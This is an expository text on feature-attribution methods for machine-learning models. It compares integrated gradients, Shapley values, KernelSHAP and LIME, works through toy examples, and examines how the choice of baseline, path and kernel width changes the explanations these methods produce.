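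The proof adds a steep linear function to the network's function so that the sum increases everywhere, as a cost function does. This is possible because a smooth function has a limited slope on a bounded region. Friedman's theorem then applies to the sum, and linearity allows the linear function's attributions to be subtracted.

The argument for the straight line has a simpler gap, which Lerma and Lucas pointed out. Symmetry restricts the path only when two features share both their baseline value and their input value. In all other cases the path can bend. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give an example:

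γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

The formula is defined for two features between 0 and 1, but we can try it on the shoes. At time t there are t left shoes and 3t⁹ right ones. The right shoes are scarcer until t is about 0.87, so they get 0.87 of the credit and the left shoe gets 0.13. This result, (0.13, 0.87), satisfies every axiom in the 2017 paper but is nearly the reverse of (1, 0).

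Lerma and Lucas call their curved path artificial and see no reason to stop using the straight line. They also tightened the proof of completeness, because the conditions stated in 2017 allow Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 although its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Common networks meet a stronger condition that excludes it.

Curved paths are also used in practice. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) uses a path that adapts to the network to reduce noise, and includes a proof that the method preserves symmetry. But a method whose path depends on the network is not linear in general, because the average of two networks may have a different path from either one.

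### Axioms that do single out integrated gradients

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove several uniqueness theorems to replace the original one. One of them needs five axioms:

- completeness,
- linearity,
- non-decreasing positivity,
- affine scale invariance, which means that changing a feature's units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and adjusting the model to match leaves the attributions unchanged, and
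- proportionality, which means that if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the attributions are proportional to the features' values.

The theorem compares all methods that compute attributions from an input, a baseline and a function. The function may be analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point, or a feed-forward network built from analytic functions and ReLUs. Such networks can have max and softmax layers. The theorem applies only where integrated gradients is defined, so it doesn't cover the case of equal numbers of left and right shoes.

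Affine scale invariance excludes the curved path above. Suppose we count the right shoes in packs of three. The input becomes (1, 1), so both features change by the same amount, the path is straight, and the left shoe gets all the credit. It is hard to defend a division that changes from (0.13, 0.87) to (1, 0) just because the right shoes were repacked.

Proportionality is more debatable. Suppose one person invests $1 and another $3, and the profit is whatever the total exceeds $3 by:

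F = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 3)

The profit is $1, and proportionality gives the investors 25 cents and 75 cents. Integrated gradients gives the same split. The gradient is 1 for both features on the last quarter of the path and 0 before that, so it averages 1/4, and multiplying by 1 and 3 gives (1/4, 3/4). This seems fair because dollars are interchangeable. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that the axiom looks more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining a model, whose features may be as different as an age and a debt.

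Another of their theorems uses completeness, linearity, dummy and an axiom called symmetric monotonicity. Under the simplest form of symmetric monotonicity, if the output never responds more strongly to feature i than to feature j, then i may not receive more credit per unit of change than j. I find this axiom easier to accept for a model because it refers only to how the output responds. For the investors, it leads to the same answer as proportionality.

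### Shapley values

The main rival is the Shapley value, a feature's average contribution over all switching orders. It comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how members of a group might divide what they produce together. For n features, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of features that does not contain i. The term v(S) is the output when the features in S have their real values and the others have their baseline values. |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

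The left shoe and the right shoes can be added in only two orders. Whichever kind is added second completes the pair and gets 1, so each kind has a Shapley value of 1/2, averaged over both orders. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this case and concede that it is "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

Each order of switching the features is a monotone path that moves one feature at a time, so the Shapley value is an average of n! path methods. It satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetry and non-decreasing positivity. The 2017 theorem excluded it only because the theorem was limited to single paths. Sundararajan and colleagues justified this limit partly by the computation it saves, since a 100 by 100 pixel picture has 10,000 features and even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network. Saving computation is a good reason to prefer a method, but it isn't evidence that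 the method divides the credit correctly. They also worried that the half-switched inputs would be off-distribution, though the dimmed pictures that integrated gradients uses can be as well.

Proportionality rules out the Shapley value because of how it divides credit. Neither investor's money exceeds $3 alone, so whoever comes second appears to create the whole profit, and the Shapley value gives each investor 50 cents. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a more extreme example, the product of x1 to the 100th power and x2, with both features at 2 and a baseline of 0. The Shapley value splits the output equally, while integrated gradients gives x1 100/101 of the output because the function multiplies by x1 100 times and by x2 once. They consider the equal split naive, given how the function is built. But someone asking what happens when a feature is missing may prefer it, since removing either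 feature reduces the output to zero.

Deng and colleagues describe the Shapley value, too, as the unique solution to a set of axioms. This does not contradict the theorems about integrated gradients, because the axioms apply to different objects. In Shapley's setting, a player is either in the game or out of it, so the only information is a table of four combinations, in which the two kinds of shoe are interchangeable. Symmetry makes their shares equal and completeness makes them add up to 1, so each share must be 1/2. For integrated gradients, the relevant values are 1 and 3, which differ, so symmetry does not apply.

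The two methods are still closely related. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed the cost-sharing rule behind integrated gradients in a 1974 book on games with so many players that each one is negligible. We can see the connection by cutting the left shoe into 1,000 tiny pieces and the three right shoes into 3,000 pieces of the same size, and treating every piece as a player. In a random order, about three right pieces arrive for each left one, so the shelf fills roughly along the straight path. Left pieces are nearly always scarcer, so they get almost all the credit, and the result approaches (1, 0) as the pieces get smaller.

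The disagreement is thus over whether a player is a whole feature or each small part of its change. Small parts make sense for income, since somebody can earn €100 more, but it is less clear what a thousandth of a word would be.

### A surrogate that returns Shapley values

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee brought the Shapley value to a wide audience of practitioners with *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). One version, KernelSHAP, fits a linear surrogate to altered copies as LIME does, but without LIME's penalty on complexity and with different weights. A copy with k of its n components on has the weight

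(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k components out of n. When k is 0 or n, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite. This means that the surrogate must match the model exactly at the baseline and at the input, which guarantees completeness.

For the shoes, the surrogate is b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂. Matching the empty shelf requires b = 0, and matching the full one requires w₁ + w₂ = 1. Each of the two remaining copies has one component on, an output of 0 and a weight of 1/(2 × 1 × 1) = 1/2. The fit therefore minimises

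½ w₁² + ½ (1 − w₁)²

The derivative is 2w₁ − 1, which is zero at w₁ = 1/2. Both coefficients are 1/2, the Shapley values.

With only two components, any pair of equal weights would have given this result. The formula first gives unequal weights at four components, where copies with one, two and three components on have weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. LIME's weights fall steadily with distance from the input, but KernelSHAP gives a nearly empty copy as much weight as a nearly complete one. Its surrogate therefore describes the whole difference between the baseline and the input, and is not local in LIME's sense.

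An exact fit needs all 2ⁿ copies, more than a million for 20 features, so in practice the software uses a random sample of them. It also commonly averages over a sample of background data instead of using one baseline. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that across five runs of KernelSHAP with the same model and inputs, the leading feature kept first place in 96 to 97% of cases on two datasets. On a third, it did so in only 70 or 80%, depending on how the background was sampled.

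### How often the methods disagree in practice

The shoes show that two defensible methods can disagree, but not how often this happens with real models. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, began by interviewing 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. All but one thought that the numbers from different methods were not directly comparable. They cared about which features came out on top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures:

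| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that appear in both explanations |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both at the same position |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both with the same sign |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that appear in both with the same position and sign |
| Rank correlation | Overall similarity of two orderings, from −1 to 1 |
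| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order |

The researchers applied the measures to LIME, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients and three other gradient methods. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants. Feature agreement looked better, but the researchers compared the top five of only seven features, so any two lists had to share at least three.

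Disagreement was worse for a network that sorted news articles by topic. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words had the same rank under both methods. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90, which is less surprising because both fit linear surrogates to the same patches. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of 0.001 when compared pixel by pixel.

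Some of this disagreement would remain even if every method worked perfectly. For the linear model 3x1 + x2, with the input (1, 10) and a baseline of zero, the gradient is (3, 1), which ranks x1 first, while integrated gradients gives (3, 10), which ranks x2 first. Both are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of one more unit and integrated gradients measures the contribution of the units already there. Krishna and colleagues found the same split on the tabular data. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with the product of gradient and input, but the two groups consistently disagreed with each other.

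*Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore treats disagreement as informative about which method is wrong only when the methods share a baseline, a path, a way of altering inputs and a definition of the output with some features absent. Few of the 15 comparisons met that standard. They are still informative about users, who see two different rankings and must decide how to act.

Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions to 25 people from universities and companies. The participants judged that 68% of the pairs mostly or completely disagreed, though this figure partly depends on which pairs the researchers selected. Participants said they would rely on KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it. In 86% of the responses about resolving disagreements, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not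 know what to do.

More recent comparisons are narrower but support the same conclusion. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features. Their rankings of those eight agreed only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.43, and with so few features even that agreement could be due to chance. LIME ranked owning a home as the most important feature, while SHAP ranked it eleventh.

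Other work from 2026 traces such differences to how the methods are set up. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes them to how a method replaces absent features and credits interactions. Even a feature that enters the model only as 2x can get different explanations, depending on whether the replacement values preserve its correlation with another feature. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) grouped the values of a continuous feature into bins while keeping the prediction model fixed. In up to 94% of cases, SHAP's attributions changed substantially although the predicted class did not. With five or more bins, LIME's attributions changed no more than between two of its own runs. But LIME drew its altered copies from the original, unbinned values, so the two methods were not explaining the same transformed problem.

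### What the axioms leave to the user

A full set of axioms can make a vague disagreement over two heat maps precise. Anyone who prefers 1/2 each for the shoes has to reject at least one of the five axioms that lead to (1, 0), and the investor example shows that proportionality is the one to examine. A theorem can't settle whether to reject it, because that depends on whether they care about a feature's presence or its amount.

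Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that there is a single best attribution method, because no method in cost sharing has every desirable property. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a similar 2022 result for explanations, which says that no single method can faithfully approximate every model's behaviour.

The axioms also take the model as given. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compared SHAP rankings across 50 models trained on the same breast cancer data. Perimeter and area, two nearly identical measurements of tumour size, swapped places in 48% of comparisons. Each ranking may have been right for its own model, so the swaps violated no axiom. But a researcher who published one of the rankings as a finding about cancer would have been reporting a result that depended on chance in training.

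The theorems also leave the choice of baseline open. If one left shoe is already on the shelf, the baseline is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), and only the right shoes change. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value then both give all the credit to the right shoes.

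## How the baseline and the path change integrated gradients

Suppose the shelf starts with two left shoes and no right ones, so the baseline is (2, 0) instead of (0, 0). The function is still min(x1, x2), and the input is still one left shoe and three right ones. Along the straight path, the number of left shoes falls steadily from two to one while the number of right shoes rises from zero to three, so the shelf has 2 − α left shoes and 3α right ones at position α.

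Right shoes are scarcer as long as 3α is less than 2 − α, which is true for the first half of the path. There the gradient is 0 for x1 and 1 for x2. On the second half, left shoes are scarcer and the gradients are 1 and 0. Each gradient therefore averages 1/2, and the attributions are

x1: (1 − 2) × 1/2 = −0.5

x2: (3 − 0) × 1/2 = 1.5

The attributions still add up to 1, but the left shoe's attribution is now negative, whereas it received all the credit when the baseline was the empty shelf. Both results are correct because the input has one more left shoe than the empty shelf and one fewer than the new baseline.

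Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no signal. Both shelves have an output of 0, so the first condition doesn't help us choose between them. The researchers added the second condition because a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can give it a score of zero for "elephant". If that picture is the baseline, the attributions may reflect its peculiarities. The second condition favours the empty shelf, but only because we know that zero means "no shoes". In a photograph, zero usually means black, which can also be the colour of an object.

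### Features that match the baseline

The formula multiplies by a pixel's distance from the baseline, so with a black baseline, a black pixel's attribution is zero however the network uses it. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows this with a photograph of a killer whale, whose black parts receive no attribution. A white baseline would cause the same problem for the white parts.

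The problem also affects dark pixels, but less severely. A pixel with brightness 0.05 needs an average gradient 18 times as large as that of a pixel with brightness 0.9 to receive the same attribution. In *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024) altered the brightness or saturation of photographs and found that integrated gradients with a black baseline failed to highlight the dark hull of a boat and the top of a boot.

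For tabular data, the usual baseline of zeros can be misleading. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A blood sugar reading of 0 would be fatal, but it would receive an attribution of 0 because it equals the baseline.

They also trained a network on pictures of handwritten digits in which the brightness of the top left corner encoded the digit y as 255 × y/9. Removing the corner confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. In pictures of the digit 0 the corner is black, so attributions with a black baseline cannot show that the network used it. Their attributions did show this, because they compared each picture with other training pictures, in which the corner has other shades.

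### Other baselines and what they explain

Sturmfels and colleagues discuss several alternatives for images. Each one changes the comparison that the attributions describe:

| Baseline | The attributions explain why the score differs from that of | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One colour | a blank picture | Pixels of that colour get nothing |
| Maximum distance | a picture with every pixel as different as possible | The baseline still contains much of the original |
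| Blurred copy | the same picture without fine detail | Pixels that resemble their neighbours get little |
| Uniform noise | a picture of random pixels | Some random pixels match the input by chance |
| Gaussian noise | the same picture with random disturbances | It treats neighbouring pixels as unrelated |
| Training examples | typical pictures from the data | The average takes longer to settle |

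Averaging over many baselines reduces the effect of chance matches. The method called expected gradients does this with training examples as the baselines. The program repeatedly draws a random training example x′ and a random position α between 0 and 1, calculates the gradient at that point on the path from x′ to x, and multiplies it by x − x′. The average of these products estimates the integrated gradients averaged over all the baselines.

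Suppose the data in the shoe example contain only our two shelves, equally often. The attributions (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1.5) then average to (0.25, 0.75). These still add up to 1, which is now the difference between the output at the input and the average output over the baselines. But neither shelf alone gives this split, and a reader who sees only 0.25 cannot tell that the left shoe's credit was positive for one comparison and negative for the other.

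Training examples are appealing baselines because they are realistic, although the mixtures of two photographs along the path are not. *Local path integration for attribution* (2023) argues that expected gradients often gives irrelevant background too much weight. This is plausible because a photograph's background differs from that of nearly every other photograph, so it receives some weight in almost every comparison.

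Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines by removing the highest-ranked pixels from 1,000 images and recording how far the network's output fell, but they did not find a best one. The blurred baseline did especially well when they removed pixels by blurring them. Any test of this kind has to define a missing pixel, and it may favour the baseline that uses the same definition.

### Two networks that differ only in their units

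A baseline can also cause problems when the predictions have not changed. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network to recognise white digits on a black background, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then made a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that black became −1 and white became 0.

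The second network has the same weights w as the first. Only the constants in its first layer differ, to compensate for the shift m:

b₂ = b₁ − w · m

Each unit in the first layer therefore receives the same total as before, and the two networks give the same answer for every picture. Both classified 98.3% of digits correctly, and their plain gradients were identical.

The two networks' integrated gradients differed when the baseline was zero for both. Zero is black for the first network, so the background gets no credit, but it is white for the second, so the white strokes of the digit get none. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a change to the input that doesn't affect the model's predictions should not affect the explanation either, a requirement they call input invariance.

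For example, suppose the first network is f₁(x) = 2x and the second is f₂(x) = 2(x + 1), and a pixel has brightness 0.75, which becomes −0.25 after the shift. Both networks return 1.5, but with a baseline of zero the pixel's attributions have opposite signs, 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 for the first network and 2 × (−0.25) = −0.5 for the second.

The natural reply is that the baseline should shift with the data. Black is −1 for the second network, and with that baseline the attribution is 2 × (−0.25 + 1) = 1.5, as before. In Kindermans and colleagues' own experiment, a baseline set to the darkest value in the data likewise gave identical maps. The reply also fits the axiom of affine scale invariance, which *Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020) states for a change of units applied to both the input and the baseline. For example, someone who converts a model from Celsius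 to Fahrenheit must also convert a baseline of 0°C to 32°F.

Kindermans and colleagues then added a picture of a checkered box to every digit, and all the baselines they tried for integrated gradients failed. A uniform baseline does not contain the box, so the box appears in the attributions. Adding the box to the baseline solves this problem too. If f₂(z + m) = f₁(z) for every z, the path from x′ + m to x + m is the original path shifted by m. The gradients of f₂ along the shifted path equal those of f₁ at the corresponding points on the original path, and the distance from baseline to input is unchanged, so the attributions are identical for any constant shift m.

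The reply is mathematically correct, but the analyst has to know what was done to the data. Someone given the second network without its documentation may well use zeros as the baseline. People who know what a digit looks like would probably notice the mistake, but Kindermans and colleagues point out that this check is harder for sound and language.

### How noise builds up along the path

Even with the baseline fixed, the choice of path can produce large attributions for pixels that seem irrelevant. *Guided Integrated Gradients* traces some of this noise to stretches of the path where the model's output hardly changes.

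At each step of the path, the change in the output is the sum, over all pixels, of the gradient times the change in the pixel's value. If the output is flat, this sum is near zero, but its terms can still be large. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have gradients of 5 and −5 and both brighten by 0.1. They receive attributions of 0.5 and −0.5, and the output stays the same. Over many steps, each pixel's attributions would cancel if the gradients pointed in random directions. In the network examined, the gradients tended to point in similar directions from one step to the next, so the attributions accumulated.

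For one photograph, the output barely changed after the first 30% of the path, but the gradients for individual pixels stayed large until the end. Most of the path could therefore add noise to the pixel attributions while adding almost nothing to their total. Using more steps to approximate the integral does not remove this noise, because the exact integral contains it too.

Off-distribution inputs make such noise more likely, because the model may give very different scores to very similar pictures near the path. The gradients between them are then steep in directions that have little to do with the path.

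The output can also rise above its final value along the path. On the path from (2, 0) to (1, 3), the shelf holds one and a half pairs at the halfway point, more than at either end. The right shoes receive a credit of 1.5 for the rise, and the left shoes receive −0.5 for the fall back to 1. Choi and colleagues measured how steadily a network's confidence rises along the path, using a rank correlation that is 1 if confidence never falls. For integrated gradients, the average correlation ranged from 0.28 to 0.88 across six image networks.

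### Guided Integrated Gradients

Guided Integrated Gradients (Guided IG) keeps the baseline but changes the path. At each step, it considers the pixels that have not yet reached their final values and moves only those whose gradients have the smallest absolute values, usually a tenth of the pixels. The method aims to keep the sum of the absolute values of all contributions as low as possible.

On the shelf with two left shoes, (2, 0), the gradient is 0 for left shoes and 1 for right shoes, so the program first removes a left shoe, which leaves the output at 0. It then adds the right shoes, which raises the output to 1. The attributions are (0, 1) instead of the straight path's (−0.5, 1.5), so left shoes no longer lose half a unit and right shoes no longer gain an extra half.

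The shoe example also shows that a method can lose linearity when its path depends on the network. Consider a second model that returns 2 for every left shoe. Its attributions from (2, 0) to (1, 3) are (−2, 0) on any path, so linearity would give (0, 1) + (−2, 0) = (−2, 1) for the sum of the two models. But in the combined model, the gradient at the start is 2 for left shoes and 1 for right ones, so the program adds the right shoes first. The number of pairs rises to 2, then falls to 1 when the program removes a left shoe, and the attributions are (−3, 2). Ordinary integrated gradients gives (−2.5, 1.5) whether we explain the models separately and add the results or explain them together.

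Guided IG still satisfies completeness and implementation invariance, but it cannot calculate all the gradients for one image in parallel because each point on the path depends on the gradients at the previous one. The path can also move far from the straight line. To limit this, the analyst can set anchors, which are points on the straight line that the path must pass through.

*Guided Integrated Gradients* reports a test that chains three paths together, from a photograph through two random points and back. The researchers argue that every pixel's attribution for this round trip should be zero, because each possible round trip has a reverse that cancels it. On three networks, Guided IG's mean squared error over 10,000 trips was between a fifth and about a quarter of the error for integrated gradients. However, the test favours any method that produces small attributions, which Guided IG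 was designed to do.

### Blur Integrated Gradients

Xu and colleagues replace the path with one that begins with a version of the picture so blurred that nothing is recognisable. The picture gets a little sharper at each later point on the path. The program then calculates the attributions as for any other path.

The blurring prevents the path from creating features that are not in the photograph. A path to a noise baseline can create them. For example, if three neighbouring pixels have equal brightness, (1, 1, 1), then halfway to a noise baseline of (0, 1, 0) they become (0.5, 1, 0.5), with a new bright spot in the middle. If the network responds to the spot, the attributions will reflect a feature of the noise. Gaussian blurring can only weaken existing peaks and dips. Xu and colleagues show that no other kind of blurring has this property and also meets a few other conditions, such as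 treating all scales alike.

Blur IG also shows how much detail the network needed. For one picture of a steel arch bridge, most of the credit came while the picture was still quite blurred, and for one of a Maltese dog it came when the fine detail returned. When the network labelled a container "eggnog", Blur IG highlighted the packaging label, while integrated gradients with a noise baseline highlighted the top of the container. The network called similar containers without the packaging label "water jug", which is better evidence for the blur map than its appearance.

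Xu and colleagues' method uses the most blurred version of the photograph as a baseline, although they say that it needs none. The attributions add up to the photograph's score minus the blurred version's score, and the analyst has to decide how much blur is enough.

Blur IG does not satisfy the symmetry axiom, which ignores where pixels are in the image. Blurring changes each pixel according to its surroundings, so two symmetric pixels can follow different paths. Xu and colleagues defend this by arguing that the axiom makes sense only for inputs without geometry, such as text.

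The path also need not be monotone. The pixels of a black dot inside a white patch on a large black background start out dark, brighten as the patch takes shape, and darken again when the dot appears. They can therefore receive attribution even though they end about as dark as they started. This helps with the killer whale, but non-monotone paths can violate non-decreasing positivity, the axiom Lundstrom and colleagues used to repair the uniqueness theorem.

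*Guided Integrated Gradients* compares attribution methods using outlines drawn by people. The figures below are the probability that a pixel inside the outline has a higher attribution than one outside it. The first two columns use ordinary photographs and the third uses 165 retinal images. All methods that need a baseline use a black image.

| Method | ImageNet | Open Images | Retina |
|---|---|---|---|
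| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Blur IG | 0.662 | 0.619 | 0.830 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |

The edge detector doesn't use the network, yet it beat integrated gradients on Open Images and came close to the other methods there. Guided IG without anchors was the best of these methods on photographs and the worst on retinas. These figures measure agreement with people's outlines, which is weak evidence about what the network used, but they show that a path suited to one kind of picture may work poorly on another.

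*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a new path that adds an image's dominant patterns first. The method finds these patterns by singular value decomposition, which separates the image into components and ranks them by how much of the image they account for. The reasoning is similar to that behind Blur IG. A straight-line path adds structure and fine noise at the same rate, although a network may respond to them very differently.

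### A baseline learned from the network

Choi and colleagues object to fixed baselines of every kind, because each makes an assumption about which features are unimportant. A black baseline does this for dark pixels, a blurred one for smooth areas and a noisy one for fine irregular texture. They derive the baseline from the network and the picture instead:

1. Change the network's parameters by one step in the direction that most increases its error on this picture, so that it partly "unlearns" the picture.
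2. Record the altered network's output for the picture.
3. Search for a small change to the picture that makes the original network give a similar output.
4. Use the changed picture as the baseline for ordinary integrated gradients.

With this baseline, the confidence of the six networks rose much more steadily, with average correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. This is partly by design, since the method looks for a nearby picture with lower confidence. A better test is whether the attributions withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to the picture that leave the label the same. After such an attack, only 35 to 41% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels were still among the top 1,000, though this was more than the 15 to 26% for integrated gradients. The results for two of the six networks are identical in every figure, so one set is probably a copying error.

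Choi and colleagues' method still requires someone to choose the size of the unlearning step and the maximum distance between the baseline and the picture, although they claim that it removes all external assumptions. They set this maximum to 0.25, which, if spread evenly, would change each of the roughly 150,000 numbers in a standard 224 by 224 colour picture by less than 0.001. The attributions then explain why the network is less confident about a nearly identical picture, not why it detects a boat instead of nothing. The third step also uses the kind of search that produces adversarial examples, which Sundararajan and colleagues specifically warned against using as baselines.

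### Can a baseline be neutral?

Sundararajan and colleagues want the model's score at the baseline to be near zero. Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution*, instead want the model's output to be nearly the same for the baseline as for the input.

Akhtar and Jalwana argue that a distant baseline mixes regions where the function behaves differently. In their example, the output rises by 1 per unit of x1 and 4 per unit of x2 when both features are at most 1. When both are above 1, the rates swap. At the input (1.5, 1.5), x1 therefore has the stronger effect. But the path from (0, 0) spends two-thirds of its length in the first region, so the attributions are 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 for x1 and 1 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 for x2. (Akhtar and Jalwana print 3.5 and 6.5, which do not follow from the formula, though x2 still has the larger value.) From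 the baseline (3, 3), which is in the same region as the input, the attributions are −6 and −1.5, and their ratio of four to one matches the local rates.

Akhtar and Jalwana prove that a baseline in the same linear region as the input always gives this agreement. But the gradient is constant within such a region, so integrated gradients reduces to the plain gradient times the difference between the input and the baseline. If the region is flat, every attribution is zero, which is the saturation problem that integrated gradients was designed to solve.

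Cui and Fan (2026), in the preprint *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, reject any condition on the baseline's score. They study DETR, a network that finds objects and predicts the edges of a box around each one. DETR returns boxes even for a black picture, and there is no reason for their coordinates to be zero. Cui and Fan therefore allow any input as the baseline, as long as the analyst presents the result as an explanation of the difference between the model's outputs for the original input and the baseline.

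They also propose judging explanations by how far the sum of the attributions is from this difference. On 1,194 photographs, the error for DETR's class probability was 0.03 when they applied integrated gradients to features late in the network and 0.27 for features from an earlier stage. It was 0.98 for ODAM, a method that uses a single gradient. This is a good check on the calculation, but it cannot show that the credit went to the right features, because giving the whole difference to one randomly chosen pixel would have an error of zero.

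Cui and Fan are right that the baseline is part of what is being explained. Their case for zeros as the baseline closest to how people and models perceive images is less convincing, since the two digit networks showed that zero can be black or white depending on the encoding. No other candidate is neutral either. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, replacing the black baseline with an average over two random ones raised the score of integrated gradients from 0.655 to 0.689 on ImageNet but lowered it from 0.833 to 0.791 on the retinal images.

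Some baselines suit a given purpose better than others. The Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract could reasonably ask to be compared with someone the company had just accepted, while a regulator might prefer the average applicant. An all-zero baseline, meaning an applicant with no income, no debts and an age of zero, would help neither of them. The right baseline for a photograph is much less clear, and if a heat map is published without its baseline, readers have to guess what the photograph was compared with.

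## How sampling and neighbourhood change a surrogate

A surrogate's coefficients depend on what replaces the words or patches that LIME removes, much as attributions depend on the baseline. They also depend on how many altered copies the program makes, how it makes them and how it weights them. In the min(x1, x2) example, the input was one left shoe and three right ones, and the reference was the empty shelf. Each kind of shoe received a coefficient of 1/2 when all four combinations had equal weight. LIME would change these coefficients by giving less weight to combinations further from the input.

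### The kernel width in the shoe example

Let the input have a weight of 1, each combination with one kind of shoe switched off a weight of a, and the empty shelf a weight of a². LIME's exponential kernel produces these weights if we measure the straight-line distance between the lists of ones and zeros. The squared distance is then the number of components switched off, and each of them multiplies the weight by

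a = exp(−1/σ²)

where σ is the kernel width.

With the left shoe on, the total weight is 1 + a, and the right shoes are on for a share 1/(1 + a) of it. With the left shoe off, the total is a + a², and their share is again 1/(1 + a). The right shoes are therefore equally common in both groups, so least squares sets the left shoe's coefficient to the weighted average output with it on minus the weighted average with it off:

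w₁ = (1 × 1 + a × 0)/(1 + a) − 0 = 1/(1 + a)

The same argument gives w₂ = 1/(1 + a). The intercept, which is also the surrogate's output for the empty shelf, is −1/(1 + a)², and R² is 2/(2 + a).

| Kernel width σ | Weight a | Each coefficient | R² | Surrogate's output for the empty shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | −0.25 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.80 | −0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.99 | −0.96 |
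| 0.25 | 0.0000001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

With a narrow kernel, each coefficient is the loss from removing that kind of shoe alone, which is the whole pair. With equal weights, it is the average of that loss and the zero loss from removing the same kind when the other is already missing. Both values are correct. A customer who wants to know the effect of one change needs the narrow kernel, while someone comparing the input with the empty shelf needs equal weights, because only then do the coefficients add up to the change in output.

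The narrow kernel's higher R² isn't enough reason to choose it, because R² uses the same weights as the surrogate. At a width of 0.5, the surrogate's prediction for the empty shelf is off by almost a whole pair, but this hardly affects R² because that combination has a weight of only 0.0003.

### What LIME recovers from a linear model

If the complex model is a weighted sum of the on/off components, least squares recovers it exactly with any kernel width, provided there are enough different copies and no penalty shrinks the coefficients. Tables of numbers are harder to handle because a column such as income has no obvious "off" value. LIME's tabular version divides each feature's range into bins, usually four with equal numbers of training examples. It draws new values from all the bins, but the surrogate's inputs record only whether each value falls in the same bin as the original.

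Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out which coefficients this procedure produces for a linear model, assuming normally distributed features and no penalty on the surrogate's coefficients. Their formula amounts to

coefficient = slope × (average value inside the bin − average value outside it)

where the kernel weights both averages. A feature with a slope of zero therefore gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. The other coefficients are proportional to the slopes, but each feature has its own constant of proportionality.

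Garreau and von Luxburg tested LIME on the model 10x1 − 10x2, which ignored eight other features. Using 10,000 copies and a width of 1, LIME correctly gave those eight features coefficients near zero. But it gave x1 about 11.4 and x2 about −4.1, although their slopes are equally steep. When the width was reduced to 0.53, x1's coefficient stayed clearly non-zero but x2's disappeared, so a user would have concluded that the model ignored x2.

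The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a slope of 10. The input's value is 0.5, in the bin from 0 to 0.67. Garreau and von Luxburg's kernel divides the squared distance by twice the squared width, and their formula then gives:

| Width | 0.3 | 0.69 | 1 | Very wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | −2.7 | 0 | 1.3 | 4.3 |

The new values are centred on the training mean of 0, and the kernel shifts their weighted centre towards the input. At a kernel width of 0.69, this centre is in the middle of the bin. Values inside and outside the bin then have the same weighted average, so being in the bin makes no difference to the average output. With a narrower kernel, the coefficient is negative even though the output rises with the feature, because the input is near the upper edge of its bin and most of the nearby values outside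 the bin are higher.

Garreau and von Luxburg advise users not to give much weight to the size of the coefficients. They also show that the surrogate and the model generally give different outputs for the input being explained, even when the model is linear and there are many copies, because the bins discard information.

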